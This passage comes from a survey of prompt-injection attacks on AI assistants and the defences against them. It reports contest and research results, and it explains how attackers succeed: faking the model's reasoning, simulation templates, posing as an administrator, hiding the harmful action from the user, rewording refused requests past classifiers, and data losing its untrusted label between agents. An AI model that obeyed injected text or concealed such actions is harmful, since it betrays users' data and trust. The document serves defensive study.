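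This favours protections that check actions, but it isn't conclusive. MELON also checks actions, by a method related to AttriGuard's, and it had the worst result of the four. The developers of AttriGuard and SIEVE ran the adaptive tests on their own products, and SIEVE's tests did not include an attacker who could learn from a second failure. The choice of search can also matter a great deal. MetaSecAlign failed 96% of the time against Nasr and colleagues, but 24.6% of the time against He, Zhu and colleagues, who used a related search limited to 200 tries.

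Both products also have trouble with the vague requests that weakened PIGuard. In all 19 of the original attacks that got past SIEVE, the user had told the assistant to follow a document, event or message whose contents the attacker had replaced, so SIEVE had no genuine version to compare it with. AttriGuard's developers do not promise to stop the extreme form of this case, in which the user hands the whole decision to a file, because they consider that user to have authorised whatever the file contains.

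### When a search finds nothing

A low success rate can mean that the protection is strong or that the search for attacks was weak. This problem arose in *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new form of fine-tuning that trains a model to respond to a page containing an injection as the original model would have responded to the clean page. On Google's open model Gemma, this reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, with almost no loss of usefulness.

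Dhouib and colleagues then tried PISmith, a program that trains an attacking model by rewarding it for each success. With most combinations of model and protection, it never succeeded. They warn that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claim only that their method resists static attacks. PISmith learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so if nothing works at first, it has nothing to learn from and may never get near a wording that would have succeeded.

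Other results show that their caution was justified. Ma and colleagues tested their own attack and four earlier adaptive attacks against DataFilter, giving each the same budget. Their attack succeeded in 33.4% of scenarios, while the best of the earlier ones succeeded in 5.7%. Testing with only the earlier attacks would have made DataFilter look about six times safer than it was. A search can also overlook a whole technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general search in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker stuck to one particular way of faking a conversation's structure.

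People also find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can never prove a protection robust and can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

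The same weakness appears when developers train models on automated attacks. He, Wang and colleagues compared two attacking programs on a small open model. PISmith succeeded about twice as often as RL-Hammer but produced worse training data. The strongest unfamiliar attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Both programs tended to find one trick and repeat it in new words, and training on thousands of these rewordings may teach a model to resist only that trick.

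Their alternative, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking program for finding different strategies. AgentDojo attacks succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time against three models trained on the results, even though the attackers could revise their messages over many tries. This is much stronger evidence than a score on fixed attacks, and it suggests that fine-tuning can do far better than MetaSecAlign did in October 2025. But PIPETTE's developers chose the attacks, and MetaSecAlign also looked strong until other people attacked it.

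### Rewording a request that the model refuses

Rewording also helps users who attempt jailbreaks. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim the same, and put each version to Google's open model Gemma-4-31B eight times. The model answered at least once for 12 of the blunt versions (1.9%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%). It answered a direct or indirect version of 344 requests that it had refused when they were blunt, and two automated graders both found harmful answers for 297 of these. Four classifiers that screen users' requests missed between 153 and 321 of the 344. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested harmless requests that models had refused, and replacing a single word with a synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models.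 None of these figures estimates how often a hostile email would take over an assistant, because both studies tested the wording of users' own requests.

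## How well do the newest models resist, and could training be enough?

The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI resist nearly all the attacks that worked on their predecessors in 2025. A strong attacker with time to experiment can still manipulate at least some of them. In a test that Google DeepMind published in November 2026, its own Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant of seven models, but it still failed in 34 of 100 scenarios. Other published failure rates for recent models are as low as 0%. The rates differ largely because the tests count different things.

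### A contest with 272,000 attempts

The AI security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest in attacking AI assistants, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios.

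Each scenario began partway through a conversation, after the user had asked for something and the assistant had made a few tool calls. The contestant wrote part of what the assistant read next, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the contestant had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The organisers chose harmful actions that resembled the user's task, so the assistant could not spot them just by checking whether they were off topic.

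The contestants also had to hide the attack from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the assistant had taken the harmful action, and a language model then judged whether the reply to the user revealed the attack. Dziemian and colleagues required this concealment because users tend to read only the final reply. The full record of tool calls is usually available, but it is too long for most people to check.

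The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest (the other four belonged to a trial round) and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. The contestants could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant has neither advantage. But the rates leave out cases where the assistant took the harmful action and then mentioned it, such as forwarding a password-reset message and telling the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and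 its reply concealed the action in only about half of those. For Opus 4.5, the share was about a quarter. Harmful actions were therefore roughly two to four times as common as the headline rates for these two models.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and resistance was weak and could have been chance. The model's family mattered more, which suggests that resistance depends heavily on how the developer trains its models.

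The attacks also had a lot in common. The most successful type imitated the model's own private reasoning, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds. With only small changes, one template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other contest model. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's much weaker Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5.

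### What 0.5% means after a hundred tries

A 0.5% success rate per attempt becomes a much larger risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt has the same 0.5% chance of success and no attempt affects another, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995^100, or about 61%. The attacker therefore has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. In the contest, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have beaten the model in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat it in only 13. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and further attempts on a hard one achieved little.

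This lowers the chance of success for an attacker who can't choose the scenario. If all the successes came from 13 equally easy scenarios and the other 24 were impossible, each attempt in an easy scenario would succeed about 1.4% of the time. After 100 attempts, the attacker would succeed in 76% of the easy scenarios and none of the others, an average of 27% across all 37 instead of 39%.

Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that, without added safeguards, a single attack on an assistant operating a graphical screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded within a few dozen tries at the 17.8% rate. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the attack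 success rate in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

Attackers can learn from failed attempts and reuse successful ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time on the same model. The 0.5% chance of success therefore no longer applies to an attacker who has found a working message, perhaps by practising on their own account.

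A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who writes to many people. If a message works on 0.5% of the assistants that read it, sending it to 100,000 people produces 500 victims on average, even if the outcomes are correlated. Contestants tailored their messages to a known conversation, so a mass mailing would probably do worse. Results would also be uneven, with most messages producing almost no victims and an occasional one producing a great many.

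### A swarm of attacking agents

By autumn 2026, the contest's attacks had mostly stopped working against the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed against 45% of the replayed attacks and Gemini 3 Pro against 16%. According to the Google DeepMind paper *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail against less than 1% of attacks carried over from the contest. The researchers built a stronger attacker to find out whether this meant the problem was solved.

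Their attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent writes candidate messages, tests them on the target model and sees how close each one came to working. The agents can read a ranking of the best messages so far and leave notes for their teammates. Each agent may test 20 messages per scenario, for a total of up to 320.

The researchers wrote 100 new scenarios in which the attacker's goal is usually harmless and unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user is booking a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the assistant record blood-pressure readings. A model that would otherwise obey injected text might still refuse to send money to a stranger because it recognises theft. Harmless goals remove that reason to refuse, so the test measures only whether the model obeys an outsider. The researchers also argue that attackers can combine harmless-looking steps into a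 harmful act.

The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. Google's defences outside the model were switched off.

| Model under attack | 150 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon attacking | 320 queries, Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
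| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario at 150 queries when the swarm ran on any of the three older Gemini models, but it began to fail when the swarm ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. That attacker was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a step the user's task required, and at rephrasing messages to avoid suspicion. The last three models in the table are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had almost no resistance to any attacker.

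The swarm also became much stronger when it could learn from one scenario to the next. In most of the tests, the researchers gave it a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. When they let Gemini 4 Argon start with an empty list and add each strategy that succeeded, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in only 5% of scenarios at 150 queries, down from 34%. The main results may therefore understate what a patient attacker could do.

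In other ways, the test is harsher than real use. In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real product, the researchers switched on Google's outside defences for Gemini 3.6 Flash and attacked it in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with harmful goals, allowing 25 queries. A version of the swarm running on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of the 80. In the main setting, which allowed 150 queries, GLM-5.3 had succeeded against the same model in about nine scenarios out of ten. The smaller experiment changed the defences, the goals and the query budget all at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

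### Training a model against an automated attacker

OpenAI has taken training against injections further than any other developer has described. It built an attacking model called GPT-Red. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call the work the largest documented training run devoted to safety. The run used about as much computing power as a recent GPT-5 model's reinforcement learning stage, in which the model learns by trial and reward.

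The method is self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train at the same time:

1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly put text.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing simulated private data. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
3. The program rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that an outsider could not control.
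4. GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack works. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
5. Both models learn from the result, and the cycle repeats.

The defender has to finish the task because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. Against a single defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, a weakness that He, Wang and colleagues also found in smaller attacking programs. It had to learn how to attack each defender when there were several with different weak points.

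OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the finished attacker succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's contest, compared with 13% for human contestants. Part of this advantage came from repeated access to the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 also did far better when it could test its attacks first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not find.

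GPT-Red also worked outside a simulation. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulated version before attacking the real one. It posed as a trusted administrator to make the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the copied contest, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4%, and none of the human contestants' old attacks worked. In tests where the user was the attacker, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI found no loss in the model's ordinary abilities, whereas the classifiers in AutoDojo's tests had made every assistant much less useful.

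The gains were smaller on less familiar attacks. The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back some kinds of task, including agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these held-back sets. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

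### Scores that cannot be compared

Anthropic has published injection results for several models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, shows that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On a more general Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

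These results are very good, but even a perfect score has a margin of error. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent might meet, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so this limit may not hold for them.

Opus 5's 2.0% isn't directly comparable with the 0.5% that the much older Opus 4.5 scored in the contest, because the 2.0% allows 15 attempts, the 0.5% counts single attempts, and the attacks were different. The table shows what some of the recent figures measure.

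| Model | Attack success rate | What the rate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | Single attempts by contestants, who also had to hide the attack | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Success within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | Under 4% | Average over GPT-Red's attempts in a copy of the contest | Wallace and colleagues |
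| GPT-5.6 | 0.05% | GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user is the attacker | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | Scenarios in which at least one of 320 queries succeeded | *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* |

OpenAI's 0.05% is the lowest figure in the table and the least relevant to a hostile email, because it covers users who try to override a developer's instructions. Its two results from the copied contest aren't directly comparable, because the 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios and the figure of under 4% for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts.

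Comparing one company's models over time is safer if the test stays the same. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, single attempts on another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time against that model and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6. But tests change, and in its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that the model resisted injections better and that it had measured this partly with a new benchmark.

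The strongest attackers are also used largely within the companies that built them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private because criminals could use it. Google DeepMind's main experiments covered four Gemini models and three open-weight ones, but no Claude or GPT model. Gemini 4 Argon's 34% therefore doesn't show that it is weaker than Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, which didn't face the same swarm.

### Is "never fully solved" good enough?

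In December 2025, OpenAI strengthened the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company still expected the risk to fall. It hopes to find new attacks before outsiders do, because it can see its models' hidden reasoning, knows its own defences and has a lot of computing power. It says it wants people to trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who is careful about security.

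The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and misplaced trust, and people can learn to recognise them, but only the developer can repair the technical flaw in language models that prompt injection exploits. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or suggests that people should accept gullible assistants because people are gullible too.

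The objection is right about responsibility, since a user can give narrower instructions but cannot retrain the model. It is weaker as an argument about what training can do, because training can make a flaw in the architecture much harder to exploit, as the results for GPT-5.6 show.

Manipulating AI assistants also differs from scamming people in scale. A story that fools one accountant may not fool the next, but millions of people may use copies of the same model, and a message that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the others. Using the same model also helps the defender, because a vendor can retrain every copy at once.

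Some outside experts doubt that automated attackers address the real problem. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, says that such testing catches obvious failures but leaves "the underlying dynamic" unchanged. He wants much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they follow. GPT-Red has since found attacks that were far from obvious, so he seems to have underrated what such testing can catch. His point about the underlying dynamic is still correct, because GPT-5.6 is more likely to ignore an outsider's instructions but its training does not prevent it from following them.

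The case for relying on steady gains is stronger than it was when Eriksen spoke. Old attacks soon stop working on new models, and the latest training has improved resistance without obviously making models less useful. OpenAI expects the process to sustain itself, because each stronger model is a better attacker and helps train a more resistant successor. Criminals may also not bother with an attack that takes hundreds of queries and expert effort when they could send ordinary phishing emails instead.

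How well a model resists then depends largely on how capable the attacker's model is. Older models almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but an equally capable one clearly could. OpenAI's results don't cover an equally capable attacker, because it built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used it to test the newer GPT-5.6. If criminals always have to use weaker models than the vendors do, training might stop most of them.

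That lead is hard to guarantee. Vendors can try to stop customers from using their best models to write attacks, and Google DeepMind's swarm ran without the safety classifiers that might have interfered. But nobody can cut off an attacker who has downloaded a model. When used as attackers, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each beat Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 queries, and future open-weight models will presumably do better. An assistant that stays on an old model will also become less safe as attackers move to new ones.

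Even if vendors keep their lead, training makes failures rarer but does not rule them out. A shop can tolerate an assistant that occasionally grants a small refund by mistake, but someone whose assistant can reset passwords and move savings may lose everything in a single failure, however low the average rate. Training could soon be enough for assistants whose mistakes are minor and reversible. It is not enough today for those with broad permissions, and Dziemian and colleagues and the Google DeepMind researchers both conclude that developers also need defences outside the model.

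## Can an assistant be safe even when its model is fooled?

Even when an assistant's model is fooled, ordinary software can stop many harmful actions by limiting what the model may do. Three such designs, CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, stopped nearly every attack in published tests, but they also make assistants complete fewer tasks. The loss is modest when the user's request specifies what to do, and large when the assistant has to work that out from a stranger's email.

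### CaMeL: fix the plan first

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and controls the tools, but never sees outside content. A quarantined model reads the outside content but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind researchers found a gap in this proposal and closed it with CaMeL.

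Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
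3. The program passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

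A malicious instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a step to the program. But it could make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's proposal did not prevent this, but CaMeL does so with the labels and the policy check.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine the plan, and the assistant can make only the tool calls in that plan. Outside text can still affect which branch of the plan the program follows. For example, if the user asked the assistant to accept any meeting request in the inbox, a stranger can put a meeting in the calendar by requesting one.

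CaMeL's control over where data goes is only as good as its policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about policies. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent false text, and it can leak information indirectly. For example, an outsider might learn something about private data from whether the program stops with an error. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's own developers demonstrated two such indirect leaks.

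In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected assistant, and used almost three times as much text. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in completion on a benchmark in which several agents cooperate on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

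They also found that the guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetches the records from a database, where an attacker has hidden an instruction. The coordinator never reads the records, but its program inserts the summary into a written request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' details to the attacker. All three agents ran CaMeL correctly, but the data lost its untrusted label as it passed between them.

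This failure was rare in a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded in an average of 0.2% of scenarios, down from 12.9%, and every remaining success involved a label lost in this way. When the researchers made agents pass untrusted data separately from instructions, no attack succeeded. But the attacks were static and mostly too old to challenge the best models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, and nearly all of the 12.9% came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

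### FIDES: keep track of what the model has read

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Its main model chooses one step at a time, like the model in an ordinary assistant, so FIDES does not require a complete plan in advance. The surrounding software labels all the data.

Each piece of data has two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything that draws on untrusted data becomes untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both.

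Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules:

- **Integrity:** the assistant may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if its decision to do so rests on trusted data.
- **Confidentiality:** the assistant may send data only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers.

With labels alone, an assistant would become almost useless once its model had read a stranger's email, because all the model's later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data under a name and shows the main model only that name. The main model can use a quarantined model to process the data, as in CaMeL.

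A user might ask the assistant to summarise the three latest emails and send them the summary on Slack. One of those emails could contain an instruction to forward password-reset messages to a stranger.

1. The main model requests the emails. The software stores them, labels them untrusted and returns only a name for them.
2. The main model asks the quarantined model to summarise whatever is stored under that name. The quarantined model reads the malicious instruction and may well believe it, but it has no tool that can forward mail. The attempted theft fails here.
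3. The software stores the summary under a new name and labels it untrusted as well.
4. The main model sends the stored summary to the user on Slack. It took both the action and the recipient from the user's request, so the integrity rule allows the call even though the message itself is untrusted.

If the main model mistakenly opened the emails itself, it might try to follow the instruction. But the software would then treat the model's decisions as untrusted and block it from forwarding anything. It would also block the Slack message that the user wanted.

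The attacker can still corrupt the summary. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter rule could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the assistant could never send a summary of mail from strangers.

FIDES guarantees that confidential data never flows directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An outsider who can see which tools the assistant uses might still infer something about the data from those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter guarantee would essentially stop the assistant from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data. By default, they also check only tool calls and treat the answer shown to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, data escaped through that kind of answer, so a product that displays outside images would have to check answers too, which FIDES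 allows.

On AgentDojo, 152 static attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. However, the researchers labelled as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that the benchmark's attackers could alter, whereas developers of a real product have to work out which data an outsider might control. Narisetty and colleagues found this step poorly specified in every design they surveyed, and they warn that the deployed form of FIDES trusts any data that developers forget to label.

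### Progent: limit what the assistant may do

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules and doesn't track where data came from. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its use, for instance that the assistant may send Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the rules from the user's request, before the assistant has read any outside content. The model can propose changes as the assistant learns more, and an attacker might influence those proposals. Progent therefore guarantees that the assistant's permissions expand only if somebody approves. It checks each proposal with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If the new rules allow no action that the old ones prohibited, they take effect automatically. Otherwise, somebody has to approve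 them.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow it only to find that email. The list includes sending a summary of recent mail over Slack, so the assistant needs permission to read mail and send Slack messages, which somebody has to approve. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox and the assistant tries to follow it, the software blocks the attempt because the rules still don't allow the assistant to send email.

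Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as one that persuades a shopping assistant to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. They say it also does nothing about false text, and that its guarantee depends on the person who approves new permissions, who may agree to something dangerous.

The main test on AgentDojo simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the rules. Attacks still succeeded in only 1.0% of scenarios, down from 39.9%, and the assistant completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. When a person reviewed the first rules and every later expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, so the reviewer had little to read.

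### Testing Progent against an attacker who adapts

These results come mostly from static attacks, though Progent also withstood AutoDojo's rewritten attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe published another adaptive test of Progent.

They attacked the model that writes Progent's rules, the part of the system most open to manipulation. They presented the malicious action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the list of permitted actions. They ran both the assistant and the rule-writing model on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated the whole test three times.

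| AgentDojo tasks | Attack success, no protection | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack success, Progent | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the average success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack by hand and did not improve it with an automated search. They suspect that making the instruction sound harmless also made the assistant less likely to follow it, so the low figure may reflect a poor attack as much as a strong defence. They did not test attacks that use only permitted actions, which Progent isn't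 designed to stop. LaunchSafe also builds its own products on this kind of defence, so it has an interest in the result.

With Progent, the assistant completed about half as many Slack and workspace tasks, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The workspace result is especially bad because no attack had succeeded there even without Progent, so there was no measured security gain to offset the lost work. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable loss when GPT-4o wrote the rules, which suggests that the small model was bad at predicting which permissions a task would need. A vendor could avoid much of the loss by using a better model, but would still have to pay for the extra calls.

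### Safe Url and the Rule of Two

The measures in today's products are mostly simpler, and each covers a narrower risk. OpenAI's Safe Url deals with leaks that occur when an assistant loads a web address containing private data. The company's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why it did not just limit its assistant to well-known sites. Many of those sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness in Microsoft Teams.

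Safe Url instead checks whether the exact address already exists on the public web. An OpenAI program collects public addresses, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in this collection, it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and the assistant can load it automatically. If it isn't, the assistant has to try another site or the user sees a warning. According to OpenAI, the check covers activity such as the pages the Atlas browser agent opens and the searches ChatGPT makes for its deep research reports.

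The check protects only against data leaking unnoticed through a page's address, and the page itself may still be false or malicious. The assistant can also still leak a little information through its choice of which public pages to open. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex, but warns that some of OpenAI's developers may forget to use it. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

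Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a rule for the whole assistant. Until models can reliably recognise prompt injection, an assistant should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

This resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers damage that needs no outside channel. An assistant that needs all three properties should not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them.

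Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that reads new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it without real private data, or have a person check its drafts to untrusted recipients before they are sent. Running it without private data would defeat its purpose, and reading mail only from trusted senders would leave much of the inbox unsorted. Checking drafts to untrusted recipients would limit the bot least, and Copilot in Outlook already works much like this.

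Meta published the rule shortly before it began testing the support assistant behind the Instagram takeovers. That assistant appears to have had all three properties, so the rule required a reliable check, which the comparison of email addresses should have provided. A developer can therefore design an assistant to follow the rule and still leave it unsafe if nobody confirms that the check works.

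Developers can also narrow an assistant's permissions for each task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid login does not establish which actions an assistant is authorised to take. A mailbox login may permit reading, sending and deleting, but an assistant writing a summary only needs to read. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs from researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that deliberately prevent an assistant from solving arbitrary tasks.

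### Do people read approval prompts?

Most of these defences ask the user to decide when the software cannot. CaMeL can ask about an unknown recipient, Progent about a new permission and Safe Url about an unfamiliar address. If users approve every request, an attacker can get past these defences just by making the assistant ask.

The best figures on user approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which by default used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

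Anthropic also tested people on commands that really were dangerous, and the results were much worse: the testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the developer website Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

Some prompts are also too obscure to help even an attentive reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the trouble in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Interviews and surveys can miss these problems if they treat each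 approval as a free choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

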